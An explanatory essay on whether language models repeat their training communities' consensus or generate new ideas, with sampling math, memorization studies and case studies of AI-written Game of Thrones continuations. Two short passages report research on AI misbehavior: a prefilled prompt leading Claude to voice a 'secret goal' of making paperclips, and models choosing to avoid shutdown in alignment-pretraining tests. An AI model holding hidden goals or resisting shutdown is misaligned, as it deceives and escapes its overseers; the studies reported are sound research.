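# Whether language models repeat the consensus of their training communities or produce new ideas

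## What it means for a model to repeat its community

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and it produces a likely continuation of whatever a user supplies, such as a question, half a story or the statement of an unsolved problem. People now use these models to look for new ideas in fiction, mathematics and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. On many of these subjects, a community has already written down its guesses at length. For example, readers of George R. R. Martin's unfinished novels, the source of *Game of Thrones*, have written at length about how the story might end. A model trained on those guesses may repeat them, or it may produce something that nobody wrote.

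In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, because that is its goal, is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this particular goal, and they think it likely that the model drew on fictional and real AI systems in its training text. They are probably right, but their argument depends on ruling out other explanations, which is much harder to do for most answers than for this one.

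### From probabilities to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the system picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts again. This is next-token prediction. The formula usually includes a setting called temperature, $T$, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it in this form:

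$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/T)}$$

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at $T = 1$ these are the probabilities the model learned. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely token. Greedy decoding always takes that token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to work out by hand, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

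Suppose a mystery novel breaks off before the detective names the murderer, and 100 readers have each posted a guess online. Sixty chose the doctor, 25 the sister, 10 the lodger and 5 the gardener. Suppose also that a model has learned exactly these shares as its probabilities for the token after "The murderer was the".

| | Readers' posts | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
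| Doctor | 60% | 100% | 82.8% | 60% | 42.7% |
| Sister | 25% | 0% | 14.4% | 25% | 27.6% |
| Lodger | 10% | 0% | 2.3% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Gardener | 5% | 0% | 0.6% | 5% | 12.3% |
| Effective number | 2.81 | 1 | 1.74 | 2.81 | 3.60 |

Sampling at temperature 1 returns the readers' ideas in proportion to how often readers wrote them. Greedy decoding always returns the doctor, so the guesses of 40 readers never appear. Temperature does not change the order of the tokens by probability, so the doctor is always the most likely. In a real vocabulary, a high temperature raises the probability of good unlikely tokens, such as the gardener, and of nonsense alike, which is why *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes it as increasing diversity at a higher risk of incoherence. Many systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens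 before sampling. Top-*p* sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. With $p = 0.9$, this removes the gardener from the example.

The bottom row of the table measures how spread out the answers are. It is calculated from the Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. For the readers' posts, the four terms are 0.306, 0.347, 0.230 and 0.150, which add up to 1.033. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy, $e^{1.033} \approx 2.81$, so the four unequal answers are as diverse as 2.81 equally common ones. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies the same quantity to a model's choice of token, where a value of 1 means effectively one option and a value of 4 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among four.

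An effective number depends on what counts as the same answer. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found some papers that compute entropy over short runs of words and others that compute it over clusters of similar texts. If a model writes 100 final chapters, all worded differently, and the murderers come out in the proportions above, the effective number is 100 by wording but still 2.81 by murderer. The second figure is the relevant one for questions about ideas.

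Users of the newest models often cannot set the temperature. According to *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's page for an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, users must leave the temperature at 1 or unset. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a GPT-5 model rejecting a temperature of 0.2. To get something other than the usual answer, these users have to change the prompt or ask many times. Finding a model's default answer is therefore a different task from finding the range of answers a user can get from it.

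### Base models and post-training

The mystery example assumed that the model's probabilities match what people wrote. That assumption fits a base model best, which is a model that has only been through pre-training, the first phase of training, where it learns to predict text. Even a base model matches only loosely, because predicting text well takes more than counting what people wrote. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model must be able to multiply, whether or not anyone has ever written out that product.

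Developers then post-train the base model on example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. This changes the probabilities directly. Post-training could raise the doctor from 60% to 95% without any reader changing their mind, or could make the gardener the most likely answer. So how often a finished assistant gives an answer is weak evidence of how popular that answer was among the people who wrote the training text.

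### Copying, consensus and sameness

People who complain that models only repeat what they were trained on may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Verbatim memorization means reproducing a passage of training text word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) test for something very close to this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They give a model the first 25 tokens of a 50-token passage and check whether greedy decoding produces the other 25 exactly.

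A model can also copy an idea in new words. Suppose one reader argued in an obscure post that the gardener is the doctor's abandoned son, and the model writes a final chapter built on that twist without sharing a sentence with the post. A search for matching text would find nothing. Copyright law would not prohibit this either, since it protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) builds this distinction into its definitions.

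In consensus reproduction, by contrast, the model gives the doctor because its training community, the people who wrote most of its training text on the subject, discussed the doctor most. The wording may be new, and the answer may have no single source.

A model can also give the same answer every time without repeating a consensus. This narrowing of its answers, when many others would be acceptable, is called mode collapse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character named Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary English novels. Hamilton and Mimno also checked the training data of OLMo 3, a model family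 whose data is public. The 11 words were rare in its web text, and only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of them, so in this case mode collapse settled on something that few people had written.

A model can also vary its answers without producing a new one. In the mystery example, the model sampled at temperature 1 varies its answers as much as the readers did, but every answer comes from the readers.

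### What the model would have written without the discussion

A model reproduces consensus when it gives an answer because its community did, meaning that it would have answered differently if the community's discussion had been missing from its training text. Agreement with the community is not enough to show this. If the clues in the novel plainly point to the doctor, a model that had never seen the forum might also name the doctor, as a careful reader would.

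Vyas and colleagues, writing about copyright, give a way to measure this. They compare a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. The stricter version of their condition, near access-freeness, requires that no output be more than $2^k$ times as probable under the first model as under the safe one, where $k$ is a number of bits. The same ratio can measure how much a community's discussion of an idea raises the probability that a model repeats it, so reproducing consensus is a matter of degree. If the model answers "doctor" 60% of the time, and an otherwise identical model trained without the forum does so 15% of the time, the forum multiplied the probability by four, or two bits. If the second model answers "doctor" 55% of the time, the forum contributed about an eighth of a bit, and the model got the answer mainly from the clues.

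Both models must get the same prompt. Vyas and colleagues note that if a prompt contains a text and asks for it back, the safe model will return it too. Likewise, if a user's question contains an idea, the model's repetition of it is no evidence about training.

What exactly should one remove? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, removed single documents. For each of three collections of text they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared how accurately the models predicted a document when they had trained on it and when they had not:

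$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{accuracy on } x \text{ without it}$$

Zhang and colleagues scored each text by comparing models trained with and without it. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, while a formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.04 because many near-copies remained in training when that one was absent. This suited their aim of finding memorized rarities and setting common phrases aside. A single text is the wrong unit for studying consensus, because the more people repeat an idea, the less any one post matters. A test for consensus has to remove the whole discussion from training.

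Removing a discussion from a model's training data is difficult. Liu and colleagues deleted every passage that their models had completed word for word and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of as few as five tokens with such a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the passages that the models could still complete had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were patterns that a model could work out, such as a list of numbered parts. Ideas survive rewording far better than passages do, so a filter for shared word runs would leave most of a discussion in place.

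Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered by topic instead, which does test what happens when a community's discussion is removed. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI, using a blocklist that caught 9.3% of the pre-training data. They then posed scenarios in which an AI must choose between an action its developers would want and a tempting one they would not, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from articles and similar sources, the base model trained with the AI discussion chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. The discussion therefore had a causal effect, though much of the behavior remained without it. But the models chose between two options the researchers had written, so the result does not show how the filter would change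 the ideas a model proposes without being given options.

Each of those training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the method is impractical as a routine check on single ideas. Prompting a current model to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier takes little computing, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove what the model learned later. A more reliable substitute is a model whose training text stops at an early date. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned only from English text published before 1930, apart from its conversational post-training. If a model like that produces an idea first published in 1950, it cannot have learned the idea from later discussion, provided that no modern text leaked into its training.

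### New to whom, and whether it is any good

If a model writes a final chapter that convicts the doctor in rhyming couplets, only the wording is new. If it convicts the postman, and nobody in its training data accuses him, the idea is new relative to the model's sources. It is new to the world only if nobody has proposed it elsewhere, such as in a private letter.

The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, draws the corresponding distinction for people. An idea can be new to the person who has it, which she calls P-creativity, or new in all of human history, which she calls H-creativity. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but not the reverse. *Creativity in a nutshell* gives the example of a girl who comes up with an image that Shakespeare had already used in *Macbeth*. Her remark is still truly imaginative, unless someone had been discussing related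 things with her and had introduced the key ideas. Copyright law makes a similar distinction. In a 1991 ruling quoted by Vyas and colleagues, the US Supreme Court explained that if two poets who don't know of each other compose identical poems, both poems are original even though neither is novel.

Experiments on research ideas mostly test whether an idea is historically new. The useful measure for them is idea novelty, which is how far an idea's central mechanism is from published work, regardless of wording. This standard is demanding because one overlooked paper can overturn a judgment that an idea is new. It also doesn't show how the model reached the idea. A model that reinvented a published method without having seen any trace of it would score zero.

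A novel idea isn't necessarily a good one. Boden requires creative ideas to be both novel and valuable, and an idea can easily be one without the other. Random combinations of words are novel but mostly senseless, as an essay on artificial imagination for IAI points out, and any model can produce them at a high enough temperature. A model that repeats the majority view, on the other hand, will often be right for the same reasons the majority is. Novelty can be checked against the existing record, but value can take much longer to settle. Boden gives the example of the discovery of dinosaurs, where scientists needed many years to agree on what, if anything, they had discovered.

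## Three views of what models do when asked for something new

People who ask models for new ideas disagree about what they get back. On the retrieval view, a model returns what its sources contain, perhaps reworded. On the reasoning view, it can reason its way to results that none of its sources contain. On the range view, a model's usual answer is the common one, but a user who asks differently can get much more from it. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and one prominent critic has changed position.

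Retraining a model without a community's discussion and seeing what changes would settle this argument, but almost nobody involved can do that. People argue mostly from experience with the models they had, so a complaint about ChatGPT in early 2023 may not apply to a model from 2026.

### The retrieval view

In June 2024 Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher known for the fast.ai online course, complained that whenever he explores something even slightly against accepted beliefs, large language models "always just rehash the commonly accepted beliefs." Willison (2024), who writes a programming blog, reposted the remark. Howard considered this worse than unhelpful because it misleads researchers into thinking there is nothing to explore.

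Howard did not name a model. The best public models that month, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered without the long private reasoning of later models. He also observed only that models agreed with the community, not why. They may have repeated the accepted belief because it was the most frequent one in the training text, because post-training had made them cautious about unpopular claims, or, in some cases, because it was right.

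Two people working on alignment had already made a harsher complaint in March 2023, when they agreed that GPT models failed to produce new ideas, even bad ones. The evidence was thin. One of them had asked ChatGPT for truly unique business ideas and got slightly wacky versions of existing ones, but allowed that better prompting might help. If they were right, the models were worse at producing new bad ideas than a random word generator. They disagreed about whether this mattered. One thought that a field as unsettled as alignment needs ideas very different from those it has. The other replied that nearly all random ideas break some known constraint on a solution, so generating them is worth little.

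A year later, a researcher on the mathematical side of alignment reported that Claude was useful for programming, but that in theoretical work it mostly agreed with the researcher and summarized their own points. Both tasks involve turning a loose description into a formal one, but two differences may explain the gap. There is much less text about alignment theory than about code, and a definition can't be tested by running it, as code can. Claude also kept proposing Constitutional AI, a training method from its developer Anthropic, as the solution to whatever alignment problem came up. This probably came from post-training, in which case Claude was repeating what Anthropic had taught it about itself. That would be a different failure from repeating the consensus of its training communities, though just as unhelpful to the user.

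These complaints are less outdated than one might expect. The same researcher found Claude 3 somewhat better, but later doubted that reasoning models were closing the gap between sounding convincing and being right. In March 2026, a contributor to *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion of theoretical alignment work, reported that the programming agent Claude Code was good at writing simple experiments, but that AI was otherwise "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus".

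Howard has conceded some points. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a post about a podcast interview he recorded in February 2026, mentions that a model now types 90% of his new code. Nick R.J. (2026), in *Highlights from the MLST podcast with Jeremy Howard*, quotes him as saying that models are quite good at one kind of creativity, combining remembered things in interesting ways. Howard thinks they are not at all good at "moving outside the distribution", meaning the training distribution, which is roughly the range of text that resembles what a model learned from.

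In the mystery example, a model that combines one reader's theory about the lodger's debts with another's about the sister's alibi can write an ending that no reader proposed. Howard's 2026 remark allows for this, which is a large concession because his 2024 remark ruled it out. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) takes up a finer scale that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2023, with tiers for interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Combining the readers' theories would be interpolation. Convicting a suspect whom no reader considered, but whom the clues support, would be closer to extrapolation, and invention might be creating a new kind of mystery.

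Howard's revised claim can't be tested as stated, because nobody can say in advance where the distribution ends. A commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* asked what could count as outside it if the inside includes everything ever written and everything one could form by recombining those texts, however abstractly. After any failure, a critic can say that the model must have gone outside the distribution, but this explains nothing unless the critic can predict the failures. Another commenter answered, correctly, that a vague description can still point to a real weakness.

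In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) contrasts the view that models reason their way to new knowledge with the view that they retrieve other people's work and present it without credit. Mossel argues that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and that the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result currently is not. The major commercial developers keep their training data private and keep updating their models, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Researchers seldom publish all their prompts, which may have contained the key idea, and seldom report failed attempts. Even a searchable copy of the training data might not help, because the result could appear there in another language or formulation.

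Mossel therefore wants the training code, training data, model and full transcript made public for any discovery that people credit to AI. Part of the concern is that an earlier author may lose credit even though no one has lied. Models usually don't claim a discovery as their own. But when a user asks about a result, the model replies that it searched and could not find it, and the user then declares the result new.

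Mossel's argument is weaker for ideas than for passages of text. The experiments Mossel cites extracted training text word for word, and Mossel expects the same to hold for ideas but cites no measurement of this. Two of the cautionary cases also concern DeepMind systems that are not language models, AlphaTensor and GNoME. Critics showed that ordinary search could find some of the matrix multiplication algorithms credited to AlphaTensor, and that many of the crystals GNoME proposed were unstable or trivial variants of known ones. Those are good reasons to be less impressed, but they do not show that either system retrieved its results.

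Mossel also uses the presence of a near-duplicate in the training data to distinguish plagiarism from reasoning. A near-duplicate is strong evidence of plagiarism, but the model might have reached the result without it, just as a careful reader might name the doctor without visiting the forum. A more promising suggestion is to compare how well a model answers questions about older and newly derived knowledge, which requires no access to the training data. A model that mainly retrieves should do much worse on questions about the new knowledge.

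### The reasoning view

The case that models reason rests on what training rewards. Marks and colleagues give the example of multiplication. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, far more than there are tokens in any training set, so no model could store every product. Learning the method takes much less space, so training favors it. The same is true wherever varied text follows a common pattern.

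How far this extends beyond arithmetic is in dispute. Mossel cites a study in which models did far worse on school math problems when researchers changed only the names or numbers. This would suggest that the models had learned the specific problems better than the method for solving them. The study tested models from 2024 and earlier.

An informal test from January 2023 shows how hard it can be to distinguish repetition from new ideas. In *Can GPT-3 produce new ideas?*, Sempere (2023) gave ChatGPT the saying that if you've never missed a plane, you spend too much time at the airport, along with a second example about typing, and asked for 20 more with the same structure. One of ChatGPT's answers was that if you've never received a speeding ticket, you're not driving fast enough. That fits the original argument well, since a driver who avoids every ticket loses time. Its line about flat tires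 (you're not driving enough) is weaker. Most of these lines were probably not in ChatGPT's training data, but Sempere had supplied the structure that made them clever.

A model can also outdo everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess game records and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They proved that sampling at a low temperature can cause this.

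Suppose, as a simplified case, that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of three mistakes, each 20% of the time. At temperature 1, a model that has learned these frequencies plays exactly as well as the players. At temperature 0.5 it finds the best move 57% of the time, and with greedy decoding it always does. Lower temperatures favor the most common move, which here is the best one because the mistakes are split three ways. If the players made the same mistake 60% of the time, the model would always make it with greedy decoding.

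Choosing the most popular option is also what made the doctor guilty in every ending of the mystery novel. It improves a chess player, because the most popular move is often the best one, but it doesn't help a novelist who wants to surprise readers. Every move in the example is one that the players themselves made. A whole game built from such moves may be one that nobody has played, and better than any of them could manage, but the argument mainly supports a claim about skill and provides much less support for one about new ideas.

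Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, a model learns which sources to follow on each subject, such as chess players on chess and cooks on cooking. In skill generalization, the effect that matters for new ideas, it gets things right that none of its sources knew. Suppose one paper reports that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, another reports that a disease depends on that enzyme, and nobody has read both. A model trained on both papers could propose the compound as a treatment.

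Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts, each of whom wrote from a limited area of knowledge in an artificial web of facts. Several kinds of diversity in the experts' data helped the model surpass them. Because the setting was artificial, the researchers knew exactly what each source knew, which nobody knows about the internet. But real sciences are much messier than this web of facts.

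One commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* argued that people also mostly invent by combining ideas, and that almost any hard problem takes a combination of three to five. If a problem needs five ideas and only three are public, a solver has to notice that those three are relevant and invent the other two. Once all five are public, the solver only has to spot and combine them, which would explain why several groups often solve an old problem at nearly the same time. The commenter thought that models have learned more of the published ideas than any person, but are worse at combining them and especially weak at inventing a missing one.

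Knowing the existing ideas may be a smaller part of the work than choosing which ones to combine. A field with 1,000 published ideas has about 8 trillion possible sets of five, and a solver needs some sense of which sets are worth examining. Another commenter doubted that combination or extrapolation describes human progress at all. The commenter argued that nothing people knew in 30,000 BC extrapolates to microchips and trips to the moon, and that people developed the steps in between without an outside teacher.

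Success stories are easier to find than good evidence. In one that alignment researchers passed around in 2025, a language model suggested a fix for a step in a synthesis that a chemist could not get to work, and the fix worked. It seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it was already online, but a search found nothing. This is weak evidence even if every detail is true. The model's training data may have included a source that a web search doesn't reach, and the chemist's question may have contained part of the diagnosis. Nor has anyone counted the chemists who received useless suggestions and so had no success to report.

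AI systems have now produced proofs of well-known open problems. These are much better evidence of new ideas, since many experts had looked for those proofs and failed. Someone who leans toward the view that models retrieve ideas can accept the proofs and still doubt that a model will come up with a new concept that mathematicians want to use. That is a narrower requirement than proving something nobody has proved.

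### The range view

Many of these judgments are based on the first thing a model wrote, or on a handful of conversations. People who hold the range view think such small samples are a poor guide to what the model could have written.

In *Mode collapse*, the writer Gwern wonders whether there will be an "overhang" of creative writing ability, meaning ability that models already have but seldom show. The suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Image generators and translation programs have no real equivalent, and Gwern suggests that this may be why illustrators and translators seem more frightened of AI than writers do. If this is right, the open release of a strong base model might suddenly reveal the hidden ability. Gwern offers this as speculation, and it doesn't establish that base models can produce new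 ideas, because a base model could vary its answers more than an assistant does and still take them all from its sources. Producing new ideas also requires some of the abilities that the reasoning view claims for models.

Another version of the view is that models fail mostly because users give them too little context. The commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* who asked what could count as outside the training distribution thought this. Claude hasn't been told what the user has already tried, why it failed, or what sort of person is asking, and plenty of users would be happy with a confident, eye-catching and shallow reply. So an empty answer may be a good response to a different task from the one the user had in mind. The more this commenter told Claude about a research problem, the closer Claude came to matching or exceeding the commenter's own competence.

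Supplying all that context was laborious, often more so than doing the work by hand, and Claude was bad at gathering it on its own. One reader asked how much of the achievement belonged to the user, since finding the right context is often a large part of solving a problem. The question is fair, and it is one reason Mossel's demand for full transcripts makes sense even to someone who rejects the rest of the argument.

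Claims about range also need a cost attached, because in principle a model can produce almost any text, including every novel that nobody has written yet. If an idea has probability $p$ of appearing in one answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ that a single attempt produces a given idea is 1%, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it. If post-training has reduced $p$ to 0.01%, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance, and the user would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The user must then recognize the idea among tens of thousands of others. Methods such as verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, aim to reduce the number of attempts needed.

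### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points that evidence can bear on.

| | Retrieval view | Reasoning view | Range view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with its community | It probably repeated the community | Both may have followed the same evidence | This is only its default answer |
| Copying | Common, above all for ideas in new words | Mostly limited to famous or much-repeated text | Common by default, less so with a better prompt |
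| Narrow answers | The sources were narrow | The question had few good answers | Post-training narrowed them |
| Unpublished ideas | Out of reach, or limited to mixtures of published ones | Within reach, especially if the pieces are public | Within reach, but rarely the first answer |
| A reliable checker | Removes errors but can't supply a missing idea | Lets a model correct itself and build on what works | Makes it practical to search through unlikely answers |

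Agreement with the community becomes informative when the popular answer differs from the one the evidence supports. Suppose the forum's favorite suspect is the doctor, but a careful reading of the clues favors the gardener. A model that retrieves should name the doctor, and one that reasons should name the gardener. If the range view is right, the model will name the doctor first, then the gardener when the user asks for a close reading.

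A high rate of verbatim memorization on ordinary requests would be evidence against the view that models mostly reason, but a low rate would not rule out the retrieval view, because Mossel expects models to rephrase the ideas they take.

The most direct way to test whether an assistant's narrow answers come from narrow training text is to compare it with the base model its developer made it from. If the training text is the cause, the base model should be narrow too. The lighthouse stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected count against that explanation for short fiction, since the recurring words were rare in the one set of web text they could check. Narrow answers also don't necessarily indicate a fault such as mode collapse. Ten chess masters may recommend the same move because it is the best one, so any measurement of narrowness needs a baseline that estimates how similar good answers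 would be anyway.

For unpublished ideas, the clearest evidence comes from testing models on results that appeared after their training ended. A model that only retrieves should almost never reach these results, while one that recombines should reach some, more often when the last missing piece was already in print. Success in those cases would therefore fit both Howard's 2026 position and the reasoning view. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to show that a necessary piece was missing from the training data, which nobody outside the company can do for most commercial models.

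Having a checker matters most in alignment research. An idea with a 1% chance of appearing in any one answer is easy to find if a computer can test the answers, but hard to find if a scarce expert has to read them all. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. It proposes using a great deal of that research to help automate the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research. Someone who holds the range view should find this plan attractive, though it doesn't yet give them a way to pick out the good conceptual ideas. A lab can quickly test how a proposed safety measure affects today's model, but it can't similarly test whether the measure will still work on a much more capable one.

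## Continuing unfinished stories: fan theories and repeated plots

Two attempts to continue *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Martin's unfinished series of novels, suggest that a match between a model's ending and a popular fan theory is much weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Fan theories look like a convenient test because fans write down their predictions before anyone knows the ending, so a model could have learned its ending from them.

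### A network trained only on the novels

In 2017 Zack Thoutt, a software engineer who had just taken an online AI course, trained a recurrent neural network on the series. This older kind of network processes text in order and carries forward a compressed record of what came before. In Vice's *A Neural Network Wrote the Next ‘Game of Thrones’ Book*, Thoutt explains that he used the 5,376 pages of the five published novels and nothing from fan-theory websites. For each chapter he gave the network a length and a character's name as the first word, and he did not edit the output.

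In the five chapters he published, Jaime kills his sister Cersei, Jon rides a dragon, and the adviser Varys poisons Daenerys. Fans had discussed all three ideas. MacDonald (2017) wrote in *Artificial intelligence is trying to write the next Game of Thrones book* that the predictions "back up some long-held fan theories", and Smithsonian magazine's *A Neural Network Attempted to Write the Next Game of Thrones Book* called the resemblance eerie.

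Thoutt's network wasn't trained on any fan text, so it can't have repeated fans' theories. This makes it a useful control, because whatever produced its matches with those theories could also produce matches in a model trained on fan forums.

The network's plots may resemble fan theories because the fans drew on the same novels. In the fourth novel, a fortune-teller predicts that a "little brother" will choke Cersei to death, and Jaime is her twin, born just after her. A careful reader could work out the theory that Jaime kills Cersei without seeing it online. But there is little sign that this network had picked up on such clues. Thoutt's project page, *GOT Book 6 Generator*, quotes the sentences that the headlines were based on. Jaime "killed Cersei and was cold and full of words", and Varys poisons Daenerys "and another of the dead men". Other passages contradict the novels. Ned Stark,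 who dies in the first novel, is alive, Jon is a Lannister, and Hodor, who can only say "Hodor", says something about a road.

It is more likely that readers picked out the sentences that happened to match fan theories. A network that has learned the characters' names and some common verbs will write many sentences in which somebody kills, poisons or rides something, and fans have theories about nearly every character. Suppose there are 300 well-known theories, and each has a 1% chance of turning up by accident in five chapters. Readers would then find three matches on average and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The press did not count the theories that the chapters failed to match.

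Two of the three predictions later came roughly true on television, where Jon rode a dragon and Varys apparently tried to have Daenerys poisoned. This is weak evidence that the network could predict the plot, because readers had already picked those sentences out of pages of nonsense for matching what fans expected, and the fans were partly right.

The network was so weak that, as a control, it can only show that matches occur without fan text. It provides little evidence of how often a capable model would produce them.

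### A model that had probably trained on the fans

In 2023 the developer Liam Swayne had ChatGPT write both missing novels. For *The Winds of Winter*, he asked for outlines of 45 chapters, had ChatGPT expand them, and had it turn each point into a scene. According to the fan site Winter Is Coming (2023), the result was 683,276 words long, compared with about 415,000 for the longest novel in Martin's series.

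Swayne was pleased with some of the twists. 80 Level's article *George R. R. Martin's Game of Thrones Book Series Finished With ChatGPT* describes one in which the Wall, a huge barrier of ice in the north, turns out to be a magical shield that holds back the Night King. Some readers recognized this as a popular fan theory and concluded that ChatGPT had been trained on Reddit posts.

They were probably right about the training data. OpenAI has not published it, but it ran to about September 2021, more than two years after the television series ended. A large sample of the web from that period would include a lot of fan discussion and many accounts of the ending. The public legal evidence is mostly about the novels. The Decoder reports that Martin and other authors, who are suing OpenAI, pointed to ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs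 Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that a judge declined to dismiss their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, relying on two outputs about Martin's books.

The twist is weak evidence that ChatGPT drew on Reddit, though, because the third novel already says that the Wall contains old and powerful spells. The Night King is a better clue, because he leads the army of the dead on television, while in the novels a similar name belongs to a man in an old legend. Unless Swayne's prompts mentioned him, he probably came from writing about the show.

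Swayne also liked a twist he hadn't seen coming, in which Jon Connington betrays Daenerys. The television series left Connington out, so ChatGPT can't have copied the twist from the show's ending. But it could have got the idea from the novels, where Connington backs a rival claimant to the throne, or from fans, who have written plenty about a clash between the two sides.

Swayne asked ChatGPT to kill important characters, but it killed none. He says this is because most writers hesitate to do so and AI "can only do what is most commonly done". That may be true of fiction in general, but people who write about this story discuss deaths constantly, and the television ending killed Daenerys, Cersei, Jaime and Varys. A model that repeated what they write would have killed some of these characters too. The habits of ordinary fiction, or post-training that discouraged violence, seem more likely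 causes. According to PC Gamer's *George R.R. Martin and other authors say OpenAI stole their books*, Swayne has removed the project from GitHub, which makes it harder to check the generated books against a full list of theories.

### How much a match is worth

The ratio used earlier to measure a forum's influence on an answer also shows how much a match is worth as evidence. Statisticians call it a likelihood ratio:

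$$LR = \frac{P(\text{theory appears} \mid \text{forum text in training})}{P(\text{theory appears} \mid \text{no forum text in training})}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, someone initially thinks a model is as likely as not to have trained on a forum, then sees one continuation that contains a theory from that forum.

| Theory | With forum text | Without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of forum text after one match |
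|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well foreshadowed | 70% | 55% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Not foreshadowed | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

The foreshadowed theory appears more often, but seeing it barely changes the odds because the model would usually have produced it anyway. Ten such matches would multiply the odds by only about 11 if they were independent, and theories about the same plot rarely are.

If the model's developer has confirmed that the forum was in the training data, the same numbers can instead be used to estimate how many continuations contain a theory because of the forum. Of every 70 continuations that contain the foreshadowed theory, about 55 would have contained it without the forum, so the forum accounts for roughly a fifth of them. It accounts for 29 of every 30 continuations that contain the other theory.

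The likelihood ratio also explains why matches that readers pick out afterwards are such weak evidence. In the example of 300 theories, a nonsense generator matches at least one of them 95% of the time. A model trained on the forum can do so at most 100% of the time, so matching at least one theory has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.05.

### Plots that repeat without a community

Models continue a story in much the same way each time, even when it has no fan forum. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

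GPT-4 had very likely seen Kafka's story and commentary on its ending in training, but it repeated neither. Its policemen are helpful, as policemen in stories usually are, but no community favors the second left. As with the lighthouses in the short stories described earlier, the model's answers were narrow but did not reflect anyone's consensus.

To measure this on a larger scale, Xu and colleagues used 50 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum and 50 summaries of television episodes, and compared the human-written versions with stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. They divided every story into short segments. At each cut they had a model write 20 alternative continuations, and they asked GPT-4 whether each later segment of the original, or something like it, appeared there. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from cut $j$ that contain segment $i$, the segment's score is

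$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

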